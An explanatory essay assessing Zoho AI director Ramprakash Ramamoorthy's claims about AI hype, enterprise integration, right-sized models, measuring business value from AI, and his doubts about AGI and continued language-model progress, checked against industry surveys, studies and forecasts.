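# Ramprakash Ramamoorthy on AI hype, AGI and the business value of AI

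## Ramamoorthy's role at Zoho and his case against AI hype

Ramprakash Ramamoorthy directs AI research at Zoho Corporation, an Indian business software company, and at ManageEngine, the Zoho division that sells tools for managing a company's computers and networks. He builds AI products that Zoho sells. In interviews since ChatGPT's release in late 2022, he has repeatedly argued that AI marketing overstates what AI does, that businesses should judge AI by what it changes in ordinary processes, and that people make too much of the prospect of human-level machine intelligence.

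Ramamoorthy came to Zoho as an intern. Watson (2024), in *Zoho's AI Director discusses right-sizing AI for business needs*, describes him as a lone AI researcher in 2011. In a staff profile that Zoho published in about 2023, he says the solo project grew into a team of more than 100 engineers in three Indian cities and Querétaro, Mexico. The team belongs to Zoho Labs, which works on problems that many Zoho products share, and it helps product teams at Zoho and ManageEngine put AI into their software. An undated author page at ManageEngine lists him as a product director for AI and machine learning, while the analyst write-up *How Zoho is building contextual privacy first AI for real business workflows* (Frost & Sullivan, March 2026) calls him head of Zoho Labs.

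Zoho sells software as a service (SaaS), which means customers pay a subscription to use sales, accounting, personnel and other programs that run on Zoho's servers. Dell, one of Zoho's suppliers, says in an undated marketing piece, *The Difference Between AI Pilots and AI That Scales*, that Zoho has more than 60 products and 150 million users. Ramamoorthy says in CIO Influence's *CIO Interview with Ramprakash Ramamoorthy, Director of AI Research, ManageEngine*, also undated, that ManageEngine has over 60 products for IT departments. Zoho calls its AI features Zia, which the analyst Jason Bloomberg (2025) dates to 2015 in *Zoho Brings Agents to its Cross-Portfolio AI-Infused Platform*.

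A large language model (LLM), such as the one behind ChatGPT, is an AI model trained on large amounts of text so that it can write, summarise and answer questions. A model's size is usually measured by its number of parameters, the numbers inside it that training adjusts. Intelligent CIO's *Why large language models are so important for enterprises*, from about 2024, puts small language models at 3 to 5 billion parameters and large ones at more than 20 billion. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools and data so that it can carry out steps of a task. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities, though definitions differ. Return on investment (ROI) is the gain from a project minus its cost, divided by its cost, so a project that costs $100,000 and brings in $130,000 has an ROI of 30 percent.

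Most of Ramamoorthy's public remarks appear in trade magazines or in pieces by analysts who met him at Zoho's own events, and the questions are mostly friendly. Intellyx's *Zoho Development Stories*, a transcript from February 2024, discloses that Zoho is an Intellyx subscriber. Bloomberg works for Intellyx, and his post is labeled "BrainBlog for Zoho". The Federal's *Can prompt engineering be a standalone career?*, undated but from about early 2025, notes that an AI model drafted the text and editors then revised it, so it is weak evidence for his exact words. Frost & Sullivan's write-up paraphrases him throughout.

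### What he thinks is inflated

Ramamoorthy said in Techitup Middle East's *ManageEngine* that hype "has been ahead of reality", and that marketing has too. The interview is undated, but in it he describes Zoho's prices "as of February 2025". He began the remark with "As always", so he seems to mean a permanent condition of the AI business rather than a new bubble.

He was more specific in Arabian Reseller's *Taking a Level-Headed Approach to AI*, which is also undated but, judging by its content, comes from early 2025. He said everybody had spent the previous year talking about LLMs, yet LLMs "weren't able to make a significant impact in the enterprise". He attributed this to the kinds of data companies use. LLMs are useful for unstructured material such as call transcripts and images, but much of a company's data is structured, such as rows in a sales database or the number of open support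 tickets. A question about structured data has one exact answer, which may change by the hour. An LLM on its own has only its training text and whatever the user pastes in, so it can easily give a plausible but wrong number.

His team had run into a version of this problem about two years earlier. Cybersecurity Asia's *ManageEngine's Commitment to AI*, undated but from about 2023, describes a test in which the team asked a generative model for the address of the best supplier of a certain component. The model could not work out the address and made one up. The team concluded that business-critical uses would need narrowly focused LLMs combined with other technology, such as scripts in SQL, the standard database query language.

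Ramamoorthy was even more critical of LLMs in IT management. He told Techitup Middle East that they had made a "minimal" difference there because their makers optimise them for natural language, while IT work involves configurations, security parameters and executable files. He prefers to use the smallest model that does a job well enough, which he calls right-sizing.

He also criticises buyers' expectations. In Aanchal Ghatak's *Why Enterprise AI won't be Plug-and-Play*, published in the Indian magazine Dataquest in August 2025, he said that many organisations expect to plug AI in and see instant change. They imagine a "magic button" that arrives through an API (a connection that lets one program call another) for perhaps $20 a month. "AI is not magic—it is plumbing," he said. By plumbing he means connecting systems that hold different pieces of one process. For example, when he travels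 to a press event, he has to get approval for a travel request and then for a separate on-duty request, because the two processes do not connect. An AI system with access to only one of them can do only a fraction of the job.

He described a more demanding case, assigning support tickets, to the analysts Annand and Randall at Zoho's 2026 analyst event. They summarized the interview in *From Digital Maturity to AI Value*. A model can learn which employee is best at which kind of ticket. But even when the model is right, the assignment is useless if that employee is on leave or overloaded, so the software also needs access to the personnel system, workload figures, reporting lines and the deadlines promised to customers.

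His best evidence for the plumbing claim is Zoho's own difficulty automating legal and product support. He told Ghatak that the last stretch of connecting things "took quite a while", even though Zoho owns the entire platform. A company with software from a dozen suppliers would presumably take longer. He didn't say how long Zoho took, and Ghatak prints this answer twice in different words, so at least one version is not an exact transcript.

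### Why he still tells companies to adopt AI

Ramamoorthy thinks AI is useful despite the hype. In the February 2024 Intellyx transcript, he said both that the hype cycle had "gone through the roof" and that "we are seeing actual value out of AI". In *How AI Is Shaping Business*, an April 2023 interview, he had said that AI was "no longer going through hype cycles" and had become mainstream. He has been inconsistent about how much hype there is, but much more consistent about AI's usefulness. His one reservation came in 2023, when he said that generative AI would be "a game changer" but that its effect on enterprises was something to wait and watch for.

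By early 2025 he was warning that companies "must ride this wave". "Missing a wave can be costly," he told Techitup Middle East, pointing to Nokia, which lost out to iPhones and Android phones, and to Tesla and Toyota, which watched BYD become the world's largest maker of electric cars. He expected widespread use of AI in enterprises within two to three years, and AI features in every software tool within five. Watson's November 2024 article paraphrases him as saying that businesses can no longer afford to ignore AI. In *AI, LLMs & Critical Thinking* (2025), the news agency PTI quotes him as saying that "it is important for everybody to make use of AI", as they did with the internet.

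He doesn't say this about every new technology. Cryptocurrency, he told Techitup Middle East, was a wave that left most enterprise workflows untouched. He had some experience to go on, since he also led ManageEngine's blockchain team. In Analytics India Magazine's *Companies Should Build An R&D-First Culture*, undated but from before 2023, he explained that most business software works inside a single company and so has no need of a full distributed ledger. The team moved to cryptography instead. "Blockchain principles are beautiful," he told Watson, but they did not suit enterprise uses. That is what it looks like when Ramamoorthy is sceptical of a technology: he stops building it. With AI he did the opposite, and went from one engineer to more than 100. "Sceptic of hype" is therefore the better description. His doubts concern how soon AI pays off, how much preparation it takes and whether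 an LLM is the right tool for a given job. (He has separate doubts about AGI.)

His view of agents combines his two attitudes. "I think this year will be the year of agents," he told Arabian Reseller in early 2025, reasoning that agents link LLMs to structured data, which fixes the weakness he had just described. He gives the example of asking who the President of the United States is and what that person's age multiplied by 80 is. Suppose someone had asked this in February 2025.

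1. An LLM working alone relies on its training text. If that text ended in mid-2024, it would point to Joe Biden, then aged 81, and the answer would come out as 6,480, provided that the model also got the multiplication right.
2. An agent first looks up the current president and finds Donald Trump.
3. It looks up his age, which was 78.
4. It passes 78 × 80 to a calculator and returns 6,240.

The model inside the agent may be the same, but it no longer has to supply facts and arithmetic from memory. The business equivalent in the same interview is an agent that queries the ticketing system for the number of open tickets. In SecurityBrief Australia's *Zoho backs smaller enterprise LLMs for AI future* (September 2025), Ramamoorthy compared an LLM without agents to an unconnected PC, and agents to its internet connection. In each of these examples the agent fetches information and reports it,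 which is much less than running a business process unattended.

### What happened in 2025 and 2026

Ramamoorthy's forecast that 2025 would be the year of agents was also modest, taken literally. He said that many agent platforms would evolve during the year and that enterprises would start building uses for them. He already knew part of this from Zoho's own product plans. Bloomberg reported in February 2025 that Zoho was launching Zia Agents, a set of ready-made agents with a studio for building others. Ramamoorthy told Techitup Middle East that a few customers were working with the studio before its general release, which he expected in June.

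In September he told SecurityBrief Australia that adoption in Australia was very good among firms with fewer than ten users and good among large enterprises, but "sluggish" in the middle market. Banks and finance companies led, with agents that check the documents behind a loan application, and he expected healthcare to be slowest because of privacy and regulation. He gave no numbers. He said large enterprises benefit because their information is scattered across systems and an agent can collect it. That is hard to reconcile with his plumbing argument from August, in which scattered systems were the obstacle. Both can be true if someone has first connected the agent to each system, but then the benefit still depends on the plumbing.

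Outside Zoho, KPMG's *The agentic AI imperative* (July 2026) reports that 88 percent of enterprises are investing in embedding agents in their systems. That is a very high figure for a technology Ramamoorthy had called the coming thing only 18 months earlier. But the figure measures investment, and a firm can invest for a long time before an agent does any regular work. KPMG also describes agents as moving from experimentation to enterprise-wide adoption in 2026, which would make 2025 the year of experiments. His forecast looks right about when agents would reach business software, but early if read as a promise that workplaces would change. He expected widespread adoption to take two to three years from early 2025, and that period has not yet ended.

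KPMG, in an account very close to Ramamoorthy's, says companies are held back no longer by the technology but by the difficulty of fitting agents into complex processes, old systems and governance rules. KPMG earns fees for helping with this, so its agreement is weaker evidence than it might seem. Bain & Company's *India Enterprise Technology Report 2026* gives similar evidence. Technology leaders at Indian companies told Bain they were tired of proofs of concept, especially AI ones, that had delivered little or no value. About 70 percent said the burden of their old systems would take significant time to overcome, and they conceded that the ROI of new technology projects in general was still largely unproven. EY's *Agentic AI report 2026* is more optimistic and describes Indian firms as moving from "hype to hard numbers", but much of what it describes is a change in how firms measure returns,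 and those returns could still be poor.

Inflated claims about AI extend beyond software sales to layoffs. In an undated article, *Forget Layoffs*, the research firm Gartner estimates that 79 percent of the layoffs it classes as AI layoffs were unrelated to AI. Gartner argues that technology executives attribute job cuts to AI because stock markets reward companies for such cuts.

Ramamoorthy's statement that LLMs had made no significant impact was about 2024. It fits with what Bain heard from Indian companies even later, but it would be much harder to defend as a description of late 2026, partly because of what Zoho's co-founder and chief scientist, Sridhar Vembu, has said. Prokerala's *AI risk real but more businesses can afford software engineers now* reports that Vembu wrote in October 2026 that "any job performed on the computer" now runs the risk that one person with AI could do the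 work of ten, and that this risk was becoming increasingly real. A month later, Hindustan Times' *'AI makes you work harder'* (2026) reported that he assigns tasks to AI agents before he goes to lunch. Vembu's warning and anecdote don't measure AI's impact, but both suggest that it is more than minimal.

Ramamoorthy's explanation for the small effect on IT, that LLMs suit natural language and not configurations and executables, has aged worse than the rest of his argument. He had already partly contradicted it in April 2023, when the one promising use of generative AI in IT that he named was writing firewall rules, which are configuration. By 2026 Zoho was offering AI-generated code on AppOS, its platform for building business applications, and Forrester's *ZohoDay 2026* describes the aim as getting a customer from a list of requirements to a working application within days. In Annand and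 Randall, Ramamoorthy calls AppOS "vibe coding with brakes", vibe coding being the practice of describing a program in plain words and letting a model write it. He has kept the older view for the raw logs and measurements that computer systems produce. He told Annand and Randall that specialised models should still find the faults in this data, and that a small language model should only explain the findings to the person on duty.

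## What he counts as business value, and what Zoho has measured

Ramamoorthy's advice to companies is consistent enough to use as a test, though he has no formula for the value of AI. He says a company should first connect its data and processes, then pick problems that tolerate some errors, and finally use the smallest model that does the job. A company could meet all these conditions for getting value from AI and still lose money. Zoho has published much less about its results than about its methods.

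### Connected data and processes

He told Ghatak that "digital maturity leads to AI maturity." Digital maturity is the extent to which a company already keeps its data and runs its processes in connected software. A company that tracks sales in spreadsheets and keeps personnel records where no other program can read them has little digital maturity. For a mid-sized Indian company without AI specialists, he recommended connecting systems, automating tasks that follow fixed rules, and not relying too heavily on "magic" APIs. He said a company that starts now will be better prepared to adopt AI in six months.

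His most frequent example is assigning support tickets. He was already using it in November 2024, when he told Watson that Zoho's software "evaluates who is available, who is overloaded, and who can meet SLAs" (the deadlines promised to customers).

The only part of this that needs AI is learning who is best at which kind of ticket. Checking who is on leave is an ordinary database lookup. So part of the benefit comes from integration that would have been useful without AI, and a company that credits all of it to AI will overstate AI's return. It can also understate that return by charging the AI project for the whole cost of connecting its systems.

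Zoho's legal help desk is a better test because Zoho tried a chatbot there before connecting the AI to company data. According to Frost & Sullivan, giving users a chatbot was not enough. The real gains, in ticket routing and efficiency, came after Zoho connected the AI to data on staff availability, customer history, organisational structure, permissions and workflow rules. The write-up gives no figures, so the case supports the order he recommends but doesn't show how much value the connections added.

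Connecting everything also creates a privacy problem, and he calls search an overlooked part of the solution. An AI system that summarises an inbox must first find the relevant messages. If that search ignores access rights, the system could show one employee another's pay. He told Ghatak that an agent at Zoho can reach only what its user is authorised to see.

Ramamoorthy's condition of digital maturity can excuse almost any failure. If an AI project disappoints, the seller can always say the customer's systems weren't ready, and Ramamoorthy names no level of maturity at which AI ought to work. But his examples include Zoho's own difficulties, which makes it harder to dismiss the idea as a salesman's excuse.

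### Problems where 80 percent is enough

Ramamoorthy advises companies to start with problems where about 80 percent accuracy is good enough. He told Techitup Middle East that AI "might not be the ideal solution" for tasks that require 100 percent accuracy, such as automated credit decisions in a bank. His reason was that "all large language models typically achieve only 80-90% accuracy". He was more ambitious with Arabian Reseller, recommending "big problems with 80% accuracy".

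Whether 80 percent is enough depends on how much work it takes to find and fix the other 20 percent. In a hypothetical example, a team has 100 tasks that take 10 minutes each by hand, or 1,000 minutes in all. An AI system does them instead and gets 80 right.

1. If staff check every answer for 2 minutes, checking takes 200 minutes.
2. They redo the 20 wrong answers by hand, which takes another 200 minutes.
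3. The total is 400 minutes, so the team saves 600.

If nobody checks, the team saves all 1,000 minutes at first, but 20 errors reach customers or the accounts. The table, which also uses invented figures, shows how the comparison changes with the number of minutes lost to each error.

| Cost of each uncaught error | By hand | AI with checking | AI without checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 1,000 | 400 | 200 |
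| 20 minutes | 1,000 | 400 | 400 |
| 50 minutes | 1,000 | 400 | 1,000 |
| 100 minutes | 1,000 | 400 | 2,000 |

Checking wastes time if each uncaught error takes less than 20 minutes to deal with. Above 20 minutes, checking saves time, and at 50 the unchecked system takes as long as doing the work by hand. With checking, the AI is worth using as long as a check takes less than 8 minutes, which is 80 percent of the time the task takes by hand. Summaries of phone calls can probably be checked well within that limit. A legal analysis might not be, if checking it requires doing the research again.

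It isn't safe to assume, as the example does, that checkers catch every error or that two minutes is realistic. Hale (2026), in *Workers are spending hours every week 'botsitting'*, reported that AI helped people deliver faster but that they then spent hours each week checking its output. If the checkers in the example miss 5 of the 20 errors, checking and redoing take 350 minutes, and the saving disappears once each missed error adds 130 minutes of work.

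His bank example is slightly wrong if taken literally. A credit decision is a prediction about whether someone will repay, and no bank officer or statistical model gets that right 100 percent of the time. The better reasons to keep an LLM from making the decision are that a bad loan costs far more than 50 minutes of somebody's wages, and that a bank may have to explain a refusal. Neither reason rules out the agents that banks use to check loan documents, since an employee can correct a misread payslip before the bank lends any money.

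The 80 percent rule is also harder to apply to agents, which carry out several steps in a row. If each step succeeds 80 percent of the time, independently of the others, a five-step process succeeds only 33 percent of the time (0.8⁵). At 95 percent per step, the figure is 77 percent, and at 99 percent it is 95 percent. A company should therefore apply his rule to the finished process rather than to each step. No single range such as 80 to 90 percent can describe every model on every task, especially if the range dates from early 2025.

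### The smallest model that works

Zoho launched Zia LLM, its own family of language models, in July 2025 with three models of 1.3 billion, 2.6 billion and 7 billion parameters. Ramamoorthy told Ghatak that the smallest might be enough to summarise a paragraph, while drafting an email to a customer might need the largest. Zoho's software, rather than the user, chooses a model to suit each task. If the user gives the answer a thumbs-down, the software can process the task again with a more capable model.

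The smaller model saves computation. For ordinary language models, the computation needed to produce each word is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, so the 1.3 billion model needs less than a fifth as much as the 7 billion one. Even if Zoho had to redo half of the small model's answers with the large one, trying the small model first would take less computation than sending everything to the large one. The more serious drawbacks are the user's lost time and the bad answers that nobody notices and so nobody marks down.

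He says that models under 7 billion parameters can handle around 80 percent of business uses, such as summarising sales notes and drafting internal emails, but he gives no count to support the figure. Even if he is right, small models could account for less than 80 percent of the value, because the remaining uses may be worth much more each. He concedes in the same interview that larger models reason better. In 2024 he had told Watson that models under 3 billion parameters suit simple jobs such as scanning receipts, and that complex generative work needs more than 50 billion.

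SoftwareReviews' *Zoho Joins Major AI Players by Launching Zia LLM* describes Zoho's 7 billion parameter model as on par with Meta's Llama 2 of the same size and similar to the 8 billion parameter version of Llama 3. The benchmarks came from Zoho, and Llama 2 was two years old by then. That performance may be good enough for summarising a sales note, which is all that right-sizing requires. The comparison does not show that Zoho's customers get better results than they would from another company's small model.

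Right-sizing sometimes means using no language model for the main work. A spam filter, in an example from Annand and Randall, can look at the age of the sender's domain, the links, the message headers and patterns in the HTML. In IT operations, ManageEngine divides the work among several tools:

- A knowledge graph, which is a map of how systems depend on one another, records that a payroll program relies on a certain database.
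- Anomaly detection notices that the database has departed from its normal behaviour, and forecasting models look for trouble ahead.
- A small LLM turns the findings into an explanation that a less experienced engineer can follow.

This design does limit the damage an LLM can do. Provided that the engineer can see the other tools' output, the LLM can't invent a fault they never found, though it can still describe a real one wrongly. Annand and Randall also give explainability as a reason for preferring smaller models, but they conflate two kinds of model. An engineer can trace a spam filter's decision to the age of a domain, but nobody can trace a sentence through an LLM's 7 billion parameters in that way, even though that is small for an LLM.

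### API calls

When Ghatak asked how clients were measuring success with Zoho's AI, Ramamoorthy replied, "The best metric so far is API usage." He put the number of API calls, or requests from programs to Zoho's AI, at 8 to 9 billion a month in 2024 and more than 16 billion in 2025. An earlier, undated article in Analytics India Magazine gives 100 million AI requests a day, or about 3 billion a month, though it may count requests differently. Ramamoorthy told Arabian Reseller that AI use on ManageEngine's cloud products rose 50 percent from 2023 to 2024, which he took as a sign that companies were "taking AI seriously".

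These figures are good evidence that Zoho's AI is in use, though some of the calls may be automatic checks that no user asked for. Zoho reports 150 million users, so 16 billion calls a month averages about 107 per user, or three or four a day. Few of these calls can have used Zia LLM, which Zoho had only just launched and was still introducing through simple features such as a "summarize" button.

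But he had been asked about clients' success, and he answered with Zoho's traffic. Traffic figures count a call that produces a useless summary the same as a call that saves an hour. The useless summary may even count as two calls, if the user marks it down and the software tries again with a larger model. Agents make call counts an even worse measure of success. Shaastra's *More for less* (2026) quotes Kamalakar Devaki, founder of the Indian AI company SandLogic, on agents that ran up huge bills because they got stuck in loops or made errors. Uber must have had a high call count too, since the same article reports that it used up its 2026 AI budget on coding assistants within four months and had to cap each employee's use.

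By 2026 some business advisers were recommending other measures. KPMG (2026) wrote in April that companies were moving from counting pilots to measuring cost savings, process times, decision quality and customer satisfaction. Zoho runs on its own software, so it could publish several of these measures for its own departments.

### AI at no extra charge

Price is normally a rough check on value. If a customer pays $10 a month for an AI feature and renews, it is presumably worth at least $10 a month to them. Ramamoorthy told Ghatak that Zoho considers AI part of the product and doesn't charge extra for using it. Customers will therefore use it even when a call is worth only a fraction of a cent to them, so usage can double without any evidence that they would pay for it. Bundled AI may still help Zoho keep customers, but that effect is hard to separate from the effect of everything else in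 the subscription.

"No extra charge" also has limits. He told Techitup Middle East that customers had paid nothing for "contextual intelligence services" as of February 2025, but that agents came with usage limits and customers could pay for more. Futurum Group's *Zoho Unveils Zia LLM, No‑Code Agent Studio, and Open Agent Interoperability* describes a similar plan for Zia LLM, in which the basic licence includes a limited number of tokens (the chunks of text AI companies use to measure usage) and customers pay for any they use beyond that. Site24x7's *ZKS AI Credits for Each Plan*, a help page for Zoho's monitoring product, lists 10,000 AI credits for several plans and none for some others. When the credits run out, Zia stops taking new requests.

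These limits could provide the missing test, because the number of customers who use up their allowance and then buy more would be much better evidence of value than 16 billion calls. Zoho may also face pressure to charge more widely, since Vembu said in August 2026 that holding prices down was becoming hard, according to the Free Press Journal.

### Twelve tickets instead of ten

Zoho's most useful figure is for its own support staff. In May 2026 NewsBytes reported a productivity gain of 20 to 25 percent, with support engineers closing 12 tickets a day instead of 10. Those ticket counts work out to 20 percent, the bottom of the range. The article is a machine-made summary of an interview, so it is poor evidence for anyone's exact words. But the claim is specific, and closing a ticket is much closer to business value than making an API call.

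Zoho's web page about AI productivity defines the term as useful output relative to time, cost and human effort. The ticket figure covers output and time but leaves out the cost of the AI. With invented numbers again, suppose an engineer costs $100 a day and closes 10 tickets, so each ticket costs $10. Two extra tickets a day are then worth $20. If the AI costs $10 per engineer per day, the ROI is 100 percent, and if it costs $20, the ROI is zero. Zoho's real cost is unknown, but Ramamoorthy says in *Zoho Enters Hardware Space With AI-Focused Server Platform* that inference (running trained models) is becoming one of the biggest expenses for software companies. Malik (2026) reports in *Zoho pauses pay hikes, trims marketing spend* that Zoho paused pay rises in October 2026 and cited server prices.

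The figure also doesn't account for quality. An engineer who closes 12 tickets, two of which customers reopen the next day, has solved 10. There is also no control group of similar engineers who did the same work in the same months without AI. Ticket counts can rise because the product has fewer hard bugs, new staff have gained experience, or managers have started watching the counts. They can also fall when AI is helping, for example if a chatbot handles the easy questions and leaves engineers with the difficult ones. Without a comparison, nobody can say how much of the 20 percent is due to AI, and the true effect could be larger or smaller.

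### What independent studies have found

The best available comparison is a study of the same kind of work, *Generative AI at Work* (2025), by the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond. They studied 5,172 customer support agents at a software company that introduced an AI assistant gradually, so they could compare agents who had the assistant with agents who did not have it yet. The assistant suggested replies during text chats, and the agent decided whether to use them. Agents with access resolved 15 percent more issues per hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents improved most, in both speed and quality. The best agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly.

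Zoho's 20 percent is therefore believable, if a little high. The study also complicates Ramamoorthy's first condition, because companies may not need to connect everything before they benefit from AI, at least where a human stays in charge of each case. The assistant had learned from the company's own support conversations, but it produced a gain by suggesting text to a person, without taking over the surrounding process. His condition matters more when the software itself has to act, as when it assigns a ticket.

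Studies of whole companies are less encouraging. *The GenAI Divide* (2025), from MIT's NANDA project, became famous for its claim that 95 percent of organisations were getting no return from generative AI. Critics objected to its small base of 52 interviews and 153 survey responses, and to its strict definition of success. The 95 percent also includes organisations that never ran a pilot. By the report's figures, 20 percent of organisations had reached a pilot with a specialised AI tool and 5 percent had successfully put one into use, so one in four of those that ran a pilot succeeded, which is still a high failure rate. The report attributed the failures mainly to tools that did not learn or fit into existing workflows. This is close to Ramamoorthy's diagnosis, but NANDA develops infrastructure for AI agents, so it has an interest in that explanation.

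Later surveys have much larger samples. Mitchell (2026) compares two of them in *AI boosts workers, but firms see no productivity gain*. In McKinsey's 2026 survey, 80 percent of respondents said AI had improved their own productivity. The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), an American research organisation, surveyed nearly 9,000 senior executives, and 83 percent said AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity. Lack of use probably doesn't fully explain this. Zoho's page on AI productivity cites a 2026 NBER study in which 69 percent of firms were actively using AI. If that share also holds for the firms in Mitchell's article, at least 52 percent of them use AI and see no difference.

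Both results can be true. An employee may write a proposal in half the time, but if it then waits a week for approval, the customer gets it hardly any sooner. Sarah Clearwater, who runs the consultancy Reframr, told Mitchell that companies expect gains to flow through to the business without changing how they organise work. Her point matches Ramamoorthy's example of the unconnected travel request, and is the strongest support he gets from outside Zoho.

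But executives' impressions are an unreliable measure of productivity, whether or not they report gains. In another article, *CEOs say AI is helping their businesses be more productive* (Hale, 2026), chief executives did report gains but lacked the metrics to be sure of them. *The big AI New Year's resolution for businesses in 2026* (Lazzaro, 2025) found that companies were starting to demand results after three years of experiments. Asking executives whether AI has helped can't separate the effect of the tools from the effect of connected systems. A direct test of Ramamoorthy's advice would give the same AI tools to companies with connected systems and companies without, then compare their costs and output.

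The economist Jason Furman judged in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026) that the signs of economy-wide productivity gains from AI were "debatable and not large". But a 20 percent gain in one company's support department would be far too small to show up in national figures.

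## His doubts about AGI and about further progress in language models

Ramamoorthy's view of AGI is poorly documented. The main source is a paragraph by Frost & Sullivan, whose analyst interviewed him at Zoho's 2026 event in Austin and found him cautious about what the analyst called "overstated narratives" around AGI and full autonomy. According to the analyst, he thinks today's models are powerful tools for helping people, summarising and improving workflows, but cannot replace business context, human accountability or sound system design. ManageEngine also advertises a video interview in which he discusses the future of AGI. In his written interviews, he does not define AGI or give a date for it.

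An opinion this vague is hard to test. He might think AGI is decades away, or that it is close but will matter less to businesses than people suppose. He might only mean that companies market ordinary chatbots as early AGI, which would be his usual complaint about hype. Frost & Sullivan's wording also concerns the models of March 2026, so someone could agree with all of it and still expect AGI in 2028.

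His analogies suggest that he doesn't expect AGI soon. He told SecurityBrief Australia in September 2025 that AI resembled digital transformation, which companies had been discussing for 20 years and still hadn't finished. "You cannot do like five things and say, I've achieved AI," he said. In the same interview he called AI "one of the pieces of the puzzle", like enterprise search or single sign-on, which lets employees log in once for all their programs. The Federal quotes him as predicting that AI will become as seamless and ubiquitous as cloud computing. Someone who expected AI to match the full range of human abilities within a few years probably wouldn't compare it to single sign-on. But he was talking about business software each time, so these analogies are weak evidence of his views on AGI.

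### What the forecasters expect

People who expect AGI soon have been much more specific. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, expects it within two to three years, according to the Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (October 2026). He uses the term in its usual sense and has proposed a demanding test, in which a system trained only on what people knew in 1911 would have to derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915.

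His co-founder Shane Legg sets a lower bar with "Minimal AGI", an artificial agent that can do the kinds of mental work people typically can. His provisional estimate is a 65% chance of reaching it before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026).

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast a narrower milestone, which they call a superhuman AI researcher. Roughly, an AI company reaches it when it would rather have only automated researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. They belong to the AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario about AI speeding up its own development. They all think this milestone will probably be reached in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows progress. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually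 all tasks before 2028.

Their main evidence is an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to. METR would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times, and guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. The estimate has a large effect on the forecast because better AI speeds up research, which produces better AI sooner.

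None of this refutes Ramamoorthy yet. Legg's estimate leaves a 35 percent chance that even Minimal AGI will not arrive before 2028. Lifland and colleagues published in a hurry and warn that their modelling may contain errors. Until this update, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given only even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. A forecast that moves so far in one update could move back. Hassabis and Legg are also forecasting a technology that their own company is trying to build.

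But "overstated" is a weak reply to a forecast with a definition, a date and a probability. To disagree with Legg in a way anyone could check, Ramamoorthy would have to say how likely he thinks Minimal AGI is before 2028. A business choosing software for the next five years can't sensibly ignore the possibility, even if it thinks the probability is only half of Legg's 65 percent.

### "Mostly incremental"

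In a 2025 interview with the Indian business site YourStory, Ramamoorthy said that progress in large language models had become "mostly incremental" and that the labs did not know where to go next. He also conceded that bigger models are better.

The best argument for his view is that making models bigger takes a lot more computation for a small improvement. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan and colleagues found that a model's average error in predicting text falls very slowly as training computation grows, roughly in proportion to the computation raised to the power of −0.05.

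1. Ten times the computation multiplies the error by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89. The error falls by 11 percent.
2. To halve the error, a lab needs 2^20 times the computation, which is about a million times as much.

Zoho faces a smaller version of the same problem. Ramamoorthy told Ghatak that Zoho had invested around $20 million in computing infrastructure from June 2024 to June 2025, while it was building models of up to 7 billion parameters. Training computation is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of training text. A 100-billion-parameter model is about 14 times as large as a 7-billion-parameter one, so if Zoho also used 14 times as much text, it would need about 200 times the computation. This helps explain his interest in "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only some of their parameters for each word.

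Ramamoorthy said in *Zoho Enters Hardware Space With AI-Focused Server Platform* that the price of one server setup had at least tripled in six months. High prices are a good reason for Zoho to economise but poor evidence that progress has stalled, because they may partly reflect how much other companies are willing to pay for more AI.

He had also seen only modest gains at work, which makes "incremental" a natural word for him to use. He told SecurityBrief Australia that productivity at Zoho's legal help desk had risen by 20 to 30 percent, "nothing more than that".

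Even so, the results since then count heavily against him. In *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), Mazeika and colleagues gave AI agents freelance projects that clients had paid human professionals to do, and counted how often the agent's work was judged at least as good. The best agent met that standard on 2.5 percent of projects. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2.

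Scores on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 rose even faster. The test puts a model into unfamiliar, game-like environments without instructions, so it has to work out the rules and the goal. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, humans could solve every environment and the leading models scored under 1 percent. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3 percent on the standard setup, according to figures Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. His *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* gives 79 percent for Claude Fable 5.2.

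A defender of Ramamoorthy could reply that many small improvements can look like a leap, because a freelance project either meets the standard or doesn't. Suppose a typical project has 20 independent steps, all of which have to go right. An agent that gets 83 percent of steps right will finish about 2.5 percent of projects. To finish 41 percent, it needs to get just under 96 percent of steps right. So "incremental" could fairly describe what happened inside the models, but it would still mislead a business, because clients pay for finished projects.

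In 2025 he had reason to be unimpressed, because an agent that fails 97.5 percent of freelance projects is not much use to most companies. But his remark was wrong about the following year, when the labs made further progress, whether or not they had known beforehand how they would do it. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed is also the opposite of what one would expect if the labs were stuck.

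Zoho is developing models of 32 billion and 100 billion parameters, according to Business Today (2026), so Ramamoorthy's doubts about progress should not be read as doubt that Zoho needs larger models. This is compatible with what he told YourStory, since a company whose largest model has 7 billion parameters can gain a lot by catching up even if the leaders have slowed down.

### Human judgement

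PTI reported in September 2025, again in paraphrase, that Ramamoorthy also thinks people will keep an advantage in reasoning and critical thinking. The words it quotes are more practical. He compared two people competing for the same project, only one of whom uses Google search, and said it was the same with LLMs: "See where it could help, and where it could not." Annand and Randall conclude from their interview with him that LLMs work best at translation and summarisation, and should not be the main reasoning engine over structured operational data. This claim is narrower and easier to defend than the claim that LLMs can't reason.

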